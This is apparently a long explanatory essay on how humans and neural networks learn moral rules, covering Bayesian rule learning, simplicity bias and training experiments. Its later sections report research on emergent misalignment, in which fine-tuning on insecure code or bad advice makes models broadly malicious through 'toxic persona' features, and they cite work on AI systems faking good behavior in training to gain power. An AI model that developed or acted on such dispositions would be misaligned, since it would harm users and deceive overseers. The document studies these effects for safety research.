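A standard formula shows how such an expectation could develop. If a learner starts with no view about what share of rules are act-based, the probability that the next rule is act-based is (a + 1) / (a + c + 2), where a is the number of act-based rules learned so far and c is the number of consequence-based ones. For a learner who has learned only consequence-based rules, that probability is 33 percent after one rule and 20 percent after three. But adults already know many rules. Someone who had learned 98 act-based rules and no others would be 99 percent sure that the next was act-based, and still 96 percent sure after three exceptions.

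Participants who shifted noticeably after three rules had probably treated the invented rules as a separate system. The studies show that people quickly form expectations about a system of rules, but not that the everyday default developed this way. Experience could also override an inborn default, and Ayars and Nichols say only that people might have learned the everyday one.

People also need a default for acts that no rule mentions. In the *Unspoken Rules* (2018) experiments, participants who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. This makes sense if they assumed that a helpful teacher lists the exceptions. Participants who learned one rule of each kind tended to think that unmentioned acts were allowed, though potential harm weakened this tendency. A short list of prohibitions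 that leaves everything else allowed is a complete morality. It is very different from classic utilitarianism, which leaves people free to choose only when several acts tie for best.

### How closely people follow the arithmetic

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle by varying two groups' shares of a population. They told 480 adults about an island with about 100 inhabitants, who belonged to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, except in one version with a single group. Participants saw four members of one group wearing, say, a ribbon, and learned that each was breaking a rule. They then judged whether a member of the other group with a ribbon was breaking it too.

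If the sampled group makes up half the island, four violations favor the narrow rule by 2^4, or 16 to 1. A learner with no initial preference would give the wide rule a probability of 1 in 17, or about 6 percent.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Probability an unbiased learner gives the wide rule | Adults' judgments that applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
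| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

Adults moved in the predicted direction, but they extended the rule to the other group far more often than the unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged five to eight. When the sampled group made up 20 percent of the island, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 38 percent of the time, and five- and six-year-olds did so 66 percent of the time. The younger children's judgments of individuals didn't depend reliably on the group's size, although the rules they stated in their own words did.

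Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a prior in favor of inclusive rules, but no single prior reproduces the adults' answers. If the percentages represent degrees of confidence, the prior odds for the wide rule must be about 240 to 1 in the first row of the table, 10 to 1 in the second and 2 to 1 in the third. If the four violations together carried only as much weight as one independent example, all three odds would be between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. Participants may have given them less weight because they suspected that whoever chose the examples had deliberately taken all four from the same group.

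These results also count against a general preference for narrow rules. People assumed that a new rule did not cover omissions, but they were fairly willing to assume that it covered strangers. The first tendency makes a learned morality less like utilitarianism, and the second makes it more so.

### What the learner has to assume

The figure of 32 to 1 depends on the assumption that scoldings are random draws from everything the rule forbids. Lopez acknowledges this, explaining that learners expect examples to be random and representative. If a teacher instead comments on whatever happens in the playground, calling some of it wrong and the rest fine, both rules predict the same comment whenever one child hits another. Five comments about hitting then leave the odds unchanged.

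Adults may also notice a punch more easily than a failure to help. If the teachers in the school example notice only a quarter of the omissions, the wide rule effectively covers 25 cases instead of 40. Each scolding then favors the narrow rule by only 1.25 to 1, and five favor it by about 3 to 1. A child who doesn't allow for the unnoticed omissions will overestimate how strongly the scoldings support the narrow rule.

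The size principle also needs a limited set of hypotheses, or a prior that favors some of them. If every logically possible rule had the same prior probability, the best one would forbid exactly the acts in the examples and nothing else. Xu and Tenenbaum made this point about words, and Partington and colleagues repeated it about rules.

Defenders of an innate moral grammar reply that this concedes much of what they claim. The learning account assumes that children already have concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, and Nichols admits that it does not explain them. Its critics add that it shows how children could learn moral rules, not that they do. They also find the rules in the experiments far too simple, since ordinary people know about self-defense, duress, negligence and the duty to rescue. These are serious objections to the claim that statistical learning explains moral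 development, but weaker objections to the narrower claim that a learner who already has the concepts, and who sees only deliberate violations, will tend to infer act-based rules.

### A learner that can only weigh welfare

With different hypotheses, a learner can end up with a morality of a different shape. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, designed a learner that doesn't consider rules about acts at all. In their model, a moral theory is a set of weights on people's welfare. The utility of person i is

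Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ,

where R stands for each person's own welfare, γᵢ is how much i cares about others rather than herself, and αᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to person j. These weights come from six kinds of relationship: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (such as between friends) and indirect reciprocity (between members of a wider cooperative community). Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.3 on kin and 0.1 on all people. Leaving the other relationships aside, her sister counts for 0.4 and a stranger for 0.1. She would save her sister rather than three strangers, but five strangers rather than her sister.

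The learner infers people's weights from such choices by hierarchical Bayesian inference, learning about individuals and their groups at the same time. It assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average, so evidence about one member helps predict the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups and gave the learner up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own kin and group. It soon inferred how those agents weighed other people's welfare, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. The simulations show that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way.

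This learner can infer that people favor their families, favor their own group or weigh everyone equally, but it cannot represent a ban on killing as such. Suppose it observes the surgeon in Transplant refusing to kill one stranger to save five others. If all six patients have the same weight, killing the one produces the higher utility, so the learner has to treat the refusal as a mistake or infer a special tie between the surgeon and the healthy patient. It might conclude that they are friends, because it infers reciprocal relationships from behavior. A learner that chooses only between act-based and consequence-based prohibitions has a different limitation, because it cannot weigh a sister against five strangers.

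### From learned rules to better ones

May admires the learning account but notes that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The account allows for this, since learners who get evidence of a wide rule should infer one, but May wants a theory that fully explains both kinds. He also objects that the evidence learners get is mostly what parents or society count as a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics.

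May's main example is the change in American attitudes toward gay people. It happened across many age groups, so it wasn't mainly due to parents teaching new rules to their children. He thinks a larger factor was people learning that someone they loved was gay, after which they could no longer consistently condemn everyone else's same-sex relationships. Nichols thinks his theory is consistent with using different evidence to move people toward more inclusive moralities, but the change May describes doesn't look much like counting violations. The model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues includes a closer match, in which the learner adjusts its general weights to fit its feelings about particular people. Affection for one outsider can therefore raise the value the learner puts on the whole group.

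*Learning social rules* accepts that a narrow reading is sensible for arbitrary rules and even for laws, but argues that moral rules should serve a purpose. Someone who asks what a rule is for may find that it would serve its purpose better if it also covered omissions. The post ends by asking whether most deontological rules could survive such questioning. Nichols (2021), in *Rational rules*, argues that at least some central parts of morality could, because they help people achieve common goals. Act-based rules, for example, are easy to follow and enforce. That is a good reason to teach them, but it is compatible with utilitarianism.

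Adults also change how much they rely on moral rules when they see the results. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one choice and cost-benefit reasoning the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before the next dilemma. Over 13 choices, they shifted toward whichever strategy had led to better consequences, and many learned something about the strategies in general. But treating consequences as feedback on a rule assumes that rules should be judged by their results. Someone who thinks that killing is wrong whatever the consequences would have no reason to give up the rule after a bad outcome.

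## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions, and simple in what sense

The people in those experiments already had concepts such as intention and harm. A neural network usually starts with random weights, so researchers can measure which functions it tends to compute before training. They can also change the network and see whether this tendency changes.

### What random networks compute

A network that receives seven yes-or-no facts about an act and answers "right" or "wrong" has 2^7, or 128, possible cases to judge. A complete morality for these cases is a string of 128 verdicts, and there are about 3 × 10^38 such strings.

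In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks of this size, without the moral labels. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which string each network computed. They estimated each string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which works like a file compressor and gives low scores to strings with repeated patterns. The rule "Wrong whenever the first fact is true" scores low because its string is 64 copies of one verdict followed by 64 of the other.

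In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found that simple strings turn up far more often than complex ones. The probability that a random network computes a function f is at most roughly

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants. Mingard and colleagues wanted to know whether this bias explains why trained networks do well on new cases, so they varied its strength. In networks with a certain activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained networks with strong and weak biases on 64 of the 128 cases until every answer was correct, then tested them on the rest.

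About 2 × 10^19 strings fit any 64 verdicts, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. The networks with the strong bias made far fewer mistakes than those with the weak one when the correct string was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The strongly biased networks also tended to settle on a string simpler than the correct one, so a moral learner of this kind might learn a cruder version of the theory that produced its examples.

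A network can favor each simple function over each complex one and still not usually compute a simple function, because there are far fewer simple functions. A particular function of complexity 20 may be 2^40 times as likely as a particular one of complexity 60, but there are also about 2^40 times as many functions of complexity 60. In the strongly biased networks, the two effects nearly canceled, and every level of complexity was about equally likely before training. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, yet most random draws produced complex ones. So an untrained network can be more likely to compute a particular short moral theory than a particular long one without being likely to compute a short one.

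A compressor also can't detect some kinds of simplicity. A short program can produce a long string of digits that looks random, and that string would score as complex on a Lempel-Ziv measure. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, but the experiments are more direct evidence of a preference for repetitive patterns than of a preference for short programs.

### Short rules that networks find hard

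Sensitivity is another measure of complexity. It counts how many of the input facts would each change the verdict if that fact alone were different. Suppose an act leaves each of seven people either better or worse off, and consider three rules:

| The act is wrong if | Facts that would change the verdict, on average |
|---|---|
| the person you made a promise to is worse off | 1 |
| more people are worse off than better off | about 2.2 |
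| an odd number of people are worse off | 7 |

The second figure is low because one person's fate decides the verdict only when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of 64 combinations. Nobody holds the third view, but it takes about one line of code, as do the other two. A learner biased toward low sensitivity would still favor the promise rule over the counting rule. This depends on how the cases are presented, because if the network received the total change in welfare as a single number, the counting rule would need only that number.

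Real networks seem to prefer functions with low sensitivity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that common language-processing models have this preference, and that transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, have a stronger simplicity bias than an older design called the LSTM. It also cites Hahn and Rofin (2024), who showed that transformers have trouble with sensitive functions because the solutions are "sharp", meaning that a small change in the weights ruins them.

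The odd-number rule is an example of parity, a standard test for networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which the transformers' bias was so extreme that they failed to learn from some noisy datasets researchers constructed, including parity tasks. A pure preference for short programs would not make parity especially hard to learn.

The review includes one result about program length, in which transformers trained on sequences learned the shortest RASP program that fit their data. But RASP is a language whose operations are modeled on what a transformer's layers can do, so a program that is short in RASP may be long in another language.

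### More data can change the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict which of several rules a network will learn. As with theories A and B, the simpler rule wins when there are few examples and the more accurate one when there are many. Suppose describing the simpler rule takes L₁ bits and encoding each label with its help takes c₁ bits on average, and L₂ and c₂ are the same figures for the more accurate rule. The switch then comes when the number of examples reaches

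N = (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂).

To test this, Marty and colleagues built a task from handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5, and it could use the digit's shape, its color or a strip of pixels at the edge of the image.

In the first experiment, shape always gave the right label, but color gave it for only 75 percent of the images because its meaning was reversed in the rest. A predictor that uses only color needs about 0.81 bits per label to correct its mistakes. If learning shapes took 1,000 bits more than learning colors, the switch from color to shape would come at about 1,230 images.

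In the second experiment, color alone did not help predict the label, while shape predicted it correctly 85 percent of the time. The strip of pixels contained one of 100 random patterns that indicated how color corresponded to the label in that image. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with color to get every label right.

The description length of a predictor is hard to measure directly, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly a network learns. They shuffled every feature except one, trained new networks on progressively larger sets of examples, and added up the extra bits that the networks trained on smaller sets needed compared with the final network. A feature that networks learn from a few examples therefore has a short description.

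They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled that feature across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. In the first experiment, networks relied on color when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and with larger datasets the networks switched to the pixel patterns. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. When color was less reliable, the first switch happened with fewer examples. In the theory, the switch is sudden, but the networks switched gradually, presumably because they could use both features at once.

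This is good evidence for the tradeoff, although the networks were small and the images artificial. It is weaker evidence for a preference for short programs, because the description lengths came from training the same kind of network. The result shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when both are available.

### What this predicts for moral examples

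Marty and colleagues didn't train anything on moral verdicts, so applying their theory to morality is an inference. Suppose the crude rule "acts that people complain about are wrong" matches 90 percent of the verdicts, and a moral theory matches 98 percent. Correcting the crude rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per verdict, and correcting the moral theory's takes about 0.14. If the moral theory takes 500 more bits to learn, a network should switch to it after about 1,500 verdicts.

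With far more verdicts, the network might stop using the theory too. Each person who supplies moral judgments has habits, and a network that learned to recognize them could predict the remaining 2 percent. But its detailed model of those raters might fail with new raters, much as the pixel patterns would fail on images with new patterns.

More data helps only if the rules disagree about some of it. When two moral theories give the same verdict in every training case, c₁ equals c₂ and the switch never happens. If the theories agree on a million everyday cases, training on those cases would leave the network with whichever theory it learns more easily. A few hundred cases like Transplant, where the theories disagree, could have more influence on which one it learns.

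Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining, earlier training on large amounts of varied data, reduces the bits needed to describe complex solutions because the network has already learned much of what they require. If pretraining cut the 500 bits to 50, the switch would come at around 150 verdicts. A language model trained on a lot of text about rights and welfare may therefore need few examples to switch from the crude rule.

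### The bias depends on the network

A neural network's simplicity bias can change with its activation function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, build on earlier evidence that the bias comes largely from the ReLU, a popular activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They used a program to design new activation functions for more than 20 datasets. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

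The new activation functions hardly improved on the ReLU for classifying images, and some closely resembled a widely used smooth variant of it. They helped much more when the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, and the more complex networks were also more accurate on that task. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits cases by one fact at a time, but the new activation functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues explain that a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, while similar images usually have the same label.

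Moral cases may resemble tabular data in this respect. Two descriptions of an operation can differ only in whether the patient consented or refused, yet have opposite verdicts. A network biased toward giving similar cases similar verdicts will tend to miss such exceptions. If moral cases are like this, a strong simplicity bias would make common-sense morality harder to learn, and changing the activation function could change which moral rule a network learns from the same examples.

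How researchers measure simplicity bias also affects what they find. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They smoothed one model's activation functions in steps, which should strengthen its simplicity bias. A measure adapted from Teney and colleagues stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, but the paper's own measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. A stronger bias went with better performance on unfamiliar kinds of images but less resistance to images altered to fool the model.

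### Simplicity as room for error

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. If a network has a single weight w, whose best value is 0, and its error is w², then w must stay within a range 0.02 wide to keep the error below 0.0001. If the error is w⁴, the range is 0.2 wide. The second range is ten times as wide, so specifying that solution takes about 3.3 fewer bits.

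For a network with many weights, the volume of weight space where the error is below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. With a single weight w, λ is 1/2 if the error is w² and 1/4 if the error is w⁴. In ordinary statistical models, λ equals half the number of parameters, but it can be much lower in neural networks because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

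Small differences in λ can have a large effect. If two solutions fit n examples equally well, Bayesian inference favors the one with the lower λ by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the factor is about a million.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this idea to extend minimum description length to neural networks. Their code gives shorter descriptions to hypotheses that take up more of the space of possible weights. They tested the measure on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that models with higher estimated coefficients were harder to compress without losing accuracy. When they compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The coefficient thus seems to measure something real about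 large models, but these estimates are for whole models, and a moral rule would be a tiny part of one.

This kind of simplicity can differ from program length. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study simple abstract computers that occasionally misread their own instructions. The more misreadings a program can tolerate, the more parameter space it occupies. For a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A, they found that only 4 of 30 independent ways of disturbing the instructions affected the output to second order. Programs that correct their own errors have a lower upper bound on their learning coefficient, so Bayesian inference could favor a longer program with error correction over a shorter, more fragile one.

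Training could favor one of two programs that always give the same output. For example, a deontological theory and its consequentialized version give the same verdicts, which a network could compute either by checking rules or by ranking outcomes. If one method tolerates disturbances better, training might favor it, and the network's verdicts wouldn't show which method it used.

Murfet and Troiani's argument is about Bayesian inference, whereas networks learn by repeated small adjustments to their weights. Mingard and colleagues found that both methods arrive at particular functions with roughly similar probabilities, but their comparison doesn't cover different ways of computing the same function.

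### Two links back to program length

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives the best reason to think networks might prefer short programs after all. The theorem covers looped networks, which apply the same layers as many times as needed, with weights stored at a fixed precision. For a function of Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute it approaches K / log₂ K, up to a fixed scale, as K grows. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so pushes toward shorter programs.

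The theorem describes the best possible network, but training may not find it, just as standard training missed Shaw and colleagues' compact solution. The theorem also holds only in the limit of very complex functions, so it can't rank two moral theories that differ by 20 bits. It doesn't explain the bias of random networks either. Musat shows that when very large looped networks get independent random weights, either almost none of them have small weights or almost none ever produce output.

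*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects the learning coefficient to the simplicity prior. It proves an upper bound on the number of bits needed to encode n observations using a version of this prior. The length of the program that describes the network is a constant in this bound, and the learning coefficient determines how fast one of the other terms grows with n. Both kinds of simplicity therefore affect the bound, but the result doesn't show that they rank rival solutions in the same order.

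### Testing whether the simpler theory wins

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith complains that people often discuss simplicity without making clear which kind they mean. He distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses for it. He also warns against "trivial simplicity", calling a hypothesis simple just because it was more probable to begin with. In that sense, a network always favors the simpler moral theory, because whichever theory it favors counts as simpler.

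Carlsmith also doubts that the complexity of a concept matters much once a network has learned it. If a model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code can pick out any of them with 50 bits, so specifying a complicated concept may take hardly more bits than specifying a simple one. He considers 50 bits negligible in a model with a trillion parameters. In the example with moral verdicts, about 150 verdicts would offset a 50-bit difference, so the difference could affect training on a small dataset but not on a large one.

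A test would have to fix the meaning of "simple" before training begins. The main candidates call for different measurements:

| Sense of "simple" | What to measure for each moral theory |
|---|---|
| Short code | Length of the shortest known program that gives its verdicts, in a language chosen beforehand |
| Few parameters | Size of the smallest network that gives its verdicts |
| Low sensitivity | How often changing one fact in a case changes the verdict |
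| Low learning coefficient | How precisely the weights must be set in a network that follows it |
| Quick to learn | Extra bits that fresh networks need while learning its verdicts |

Each theory also has to be stated precisely enough to determine a verdict on every case in a shared collection, including cases where the theories disagree. This may be the hardest part for virtue ethics. Researchers could then train networks only on cases where the theories agree and test them on the rest. They could repeat this with some disputed cases added to the training data, using the formula from Marty and colleagues to predict how many it takes to change the result. They would need to try several kinds of network and several ways of describing the cases, since either can change which rule is easiest to learn. If the networks' answers kept matching the theory that the chosen measure ranked as more complex,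 the claim would be false for that measure, even if it held for another.

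## Training experiments: when a broad moral disposition is easier to learn than a narrow one

The existing experiments closest to such a test concern bad behavior rather than rival moral theories. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small new dataset. The answers in this dataset contained deliberately insecure code. The examples dealt only with programming, but the model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment.

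At least two rules fit such examples, one to write insecure code and the other to harm people in general. Fine-tuning usually scores only the model's answers, not the questions, and both rules predict insecure code in reply to a programming question. The examples therefore don't count against the broad rule, and the size principle doesn't favor the narrow one, even though every example involved code. In MDL terms, L(D|H), the length of the data when encoded using the rule, is about the same for both, so the outcome depends on which rule the network can express more easily. This makes emergent misalignment the closest thing we have to a test of simplicity bias on moral content.

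### Why narrow misconduct is harder to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the broad solution with the narrow one. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which normally makes a model behave badly on other topics too. To limit the bad advice to medicine, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The penalty used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This worked, so the network can represent the narrow solution, even though ordinary training doesn't produce it.

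They then compared how efficient and stable the two solutions were. A solution is efficient if it fits the training examples well with only a small change to the model, and stable if it still fits them after random noise disturbs that change. The broad solution did better on both. These measures are close to two of the senses of simplicity for networks, namely small weights and room for error.

The narrow rule "give harmful advice, but only about medicine" is probably harder to learn because it contains the broad rule plus a condition, like the infants' combined rule about syllables. But efficiency and stability are measured starting from the pretrained model, so they show how easily training can make that model harmful, not how many bits it would take to describe harmfulness from scratch.

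In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They hoped to find a run that learned the financial advice at least as well as another run but behaved better on other topics. The differences were small and shrank as they collected more answers. In most of their experiments, a model that fit its training examples more closely also behaved worse on other topics.

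The search covered one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are all broadly misaligned. Their result is consistent with the comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who needed a penalty to keep the bad behavior narrow.

Some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most upvoted answers also made models somewhat misaligned, though less than the most downvoted ones did. But lost safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in models that had never had safety training.

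None of these experiments compares moral theories. A utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would all condemn both the model that gives bad advice about everything and the one that gives it only about medicine. The two models differ in how widely they misbehave. If networks learn one disposition for all topics more easily, that counts against a morality made up of separate rules for medicine, finance and code. But it doesn't help us choose between classic utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, which all apply to every area of life.

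### Where the broad disposition comes from

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. After fine-tuning, several features associated with misaligned characters were stronger. One of these, which they call the toxic persona feature, controlled the misbehavior most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

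The models seem to have acquired these characters from ordinary text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and found that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers, and adjusting them in misaligned models reduced misbehavior almost to its original level. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm.

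The idea that models become villains after reading about villains is compatible with the explanation from simplicity. Pretraining gives the model something like a ready-made concept of a villain, and with that concept, "act like a villain" takes few bits to specify. To show that the stories created the features, someone would have to pretrain a model without those stories. Such a model might learn to give bad advice about medicine alone more easily than it learns to behave badly in general. In that case, the advantage of the broad solution in ordinary models would reflect our literature rather than the complexity of evil.

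Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the starting model matters. They measured its internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning and used these measurements to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer each question. The predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation. The rest presumably depends partly on the training examples, since different datasets led to misbehavior on different questions.

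### Opinions that spread together

When a model is fine-tuned on one subject, opinions that reasonable people hold can also spread to its answers on other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, and they never mentioned parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers. They then asked each copy about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice, medicine, moral reasoning and vacations, and had a language model rate the political lean of each reply from 0 to 1.

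| Training data | Average shift on other topics (positive = left) |
|---|---|
| 200 left-leaning answers about economics | +0.168 |
| 200 right-leaning answers about economics | −0.186 |
| 62 left-leaning answers about business and finance | +0.131 |
| 62 right-leaning answers about business and finance | −0.135 |
| 50 answers about hiring and workplace policy | +0.152 |

Replies to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's instructions, instead of training on them, usually shifted its opinions on other topics in the same direction, but by less. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data also reduced the shift. The left-trained model still leaned left in all ten main categories, but the right-trained model shifted noticeably in only two. The effect was smaller in Google's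 Gemma-3, at +0.09 and −0.04.

Some of the results may reflect associations between words rather than inference from political principles. A person who learns that someone opposes price controls and subsidies might guess that they value individual liberty, then work out what they would think about drug laws. That kind of reasoning wouldn't explain how the models answered 160 questions from Graham and colleagues about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Right-trained models chose the option associated with "right" about 54 percent of the time, left-trained models about 41 percent, and the original model 47 percent. The shift didn't extend to east and west, so Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words.

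A model trained to prefer classical music, in the voice of a snobbish professor, also took on an odd mix of views, moving politically right on some subjects and left on the environment. The researchers suggest it had learned a character who doesn't fit neatly on one political side. They leave open what causes the overall effect, but a cluster of views and mannerisms that occur together in text would explain these results better than a single principle would.

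The same could happen with moral theories. A model fine-tuned on refusals to lie might become more Kantian, or only more formal, more religious or more cautious, depending on who refuses to lie in the text it has read. Researchers couldn't distinguish these possibilities from its answers about lying, so they would have to test it on cases where a Kantian and a cautious person disagree.

### One principle or a long list

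Developers also train models on written principles, so they have to decide how long a value specification should be. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model judges answers in place of human raters, using a list of principles called a constitution.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single principle, roughly that the assistant should do what is best for humanity, could replace a list of principles. The largest models they tested generalized well from it. They were harmless and expressed no interest in things like power. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model trained this way was also better at detecting harmful content than one trained on human feedback. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

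The experiment is old for this field. The principle it tested, like theory A, is short only because the model already has a detailed idea of what is good for people. Kundu and colleagues point out that the model fills in the principle's meaning from its training data, which may favor some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before people use the model.

A model trained on the principle need not be utilitarian, even though the principle sounds utilitarian. Nearly every moral theory says that an assistant shouldn't try to gain power or help people hurt each other, so a model that follows any of these theories could do well on tests of harmlessness. If the model learned the principle as ordinary decency, it would refuse to kill the healthy patient in Transplant. Harmlessness scores also don't show how closely a model follows the words of its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) observes that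 researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles in their constitutions.

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, but the company now says that models need to understand the reasons for what they are asked to do. It expects that a model will handle new situations better if it applies broad principles than if it follows specific rules mechanically. It also acknowledges that rules sometimes have advantages, such as more predictable behavior.

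Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favors good judgment over clear rules and decision procedures, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. One reason is how rules generalize. Anthropic worries that a model taught always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help the person, may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. The rule would then teach a general trait that nobody intended, much as training on insecure code did.

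The document is closest to virtue ethics among the moral theories, because it relies on character and practical wisdom to settle cases that no rule anticipates. But it runs to dozens of pages, far more than a list of rules would need. If it works, it probably does so by pointing the model toward a kind of character that it already learned in pretraining, and the description length of that character is unknown.

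Some evidence suggests that good traits can spread as bad ones do. In 2026, OpenAI researchers led by Jagadeesh used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic scenarios that targeted traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on several broader tests of its values, but OpenAI did not release the details of its training data.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own scenarios. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in areas the training hadn't covered and became better at resisting prompts that told it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien think their scenarios may not have been good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models may have had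 less room to improve.

This supports part of Anthropic's reasoning, but it doesn't compare judgment with rules. To compare them, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same cases and verdicts, explaining the verdicts to one copy by fixed rules and to the other by the purposes behind those rules. Any difference in the copies' verdicts on new cases would come from the explanations.

### Rewards based on moral theories

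Developers can also write a moral theory directly into the reward. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi did this in 2024 with language models that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher in any one round by defecting, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

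The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalizes a player for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round, and is otherwise zero. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The total is then 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does, and 2 if neither does, so cooperating adds 2 to the utilitarian reward whatever the other player does. The deontological reward is zero for either move after the other player defects, so it permits both constant cooperation and retaliation.

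As with the two concert tickets, the deontological rule depends on what happened earlier, so the model's input has to include the other player's last move.

Constant cooperation earns the best possible reward under both theories, so a model that always cooperates might have learned either of them, or just a habit of choosing one word. Researchers can test for this by having the model play other games. Tennant and colleagues found that certain moral strategies carried over to several other simple games, and that moral rewards could make a model unlearn selfish play. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and the new games were similar to the old one, so it is hard to show that the model had learned anything general. It proposes training models on moral reasoning as well as on their final choices.

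A small change to the payoffs would make the theories recommend different actions. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 4, for a total of 8, and the other player always copies one's last move. Starting from mutual cooperation, a utilitarian should switch to defecting, because the total drops from 6 to 4 for one round but is 8 in every round after that. The deontological rule forbids the first defection, so a player who follows it never reaches the higher total.

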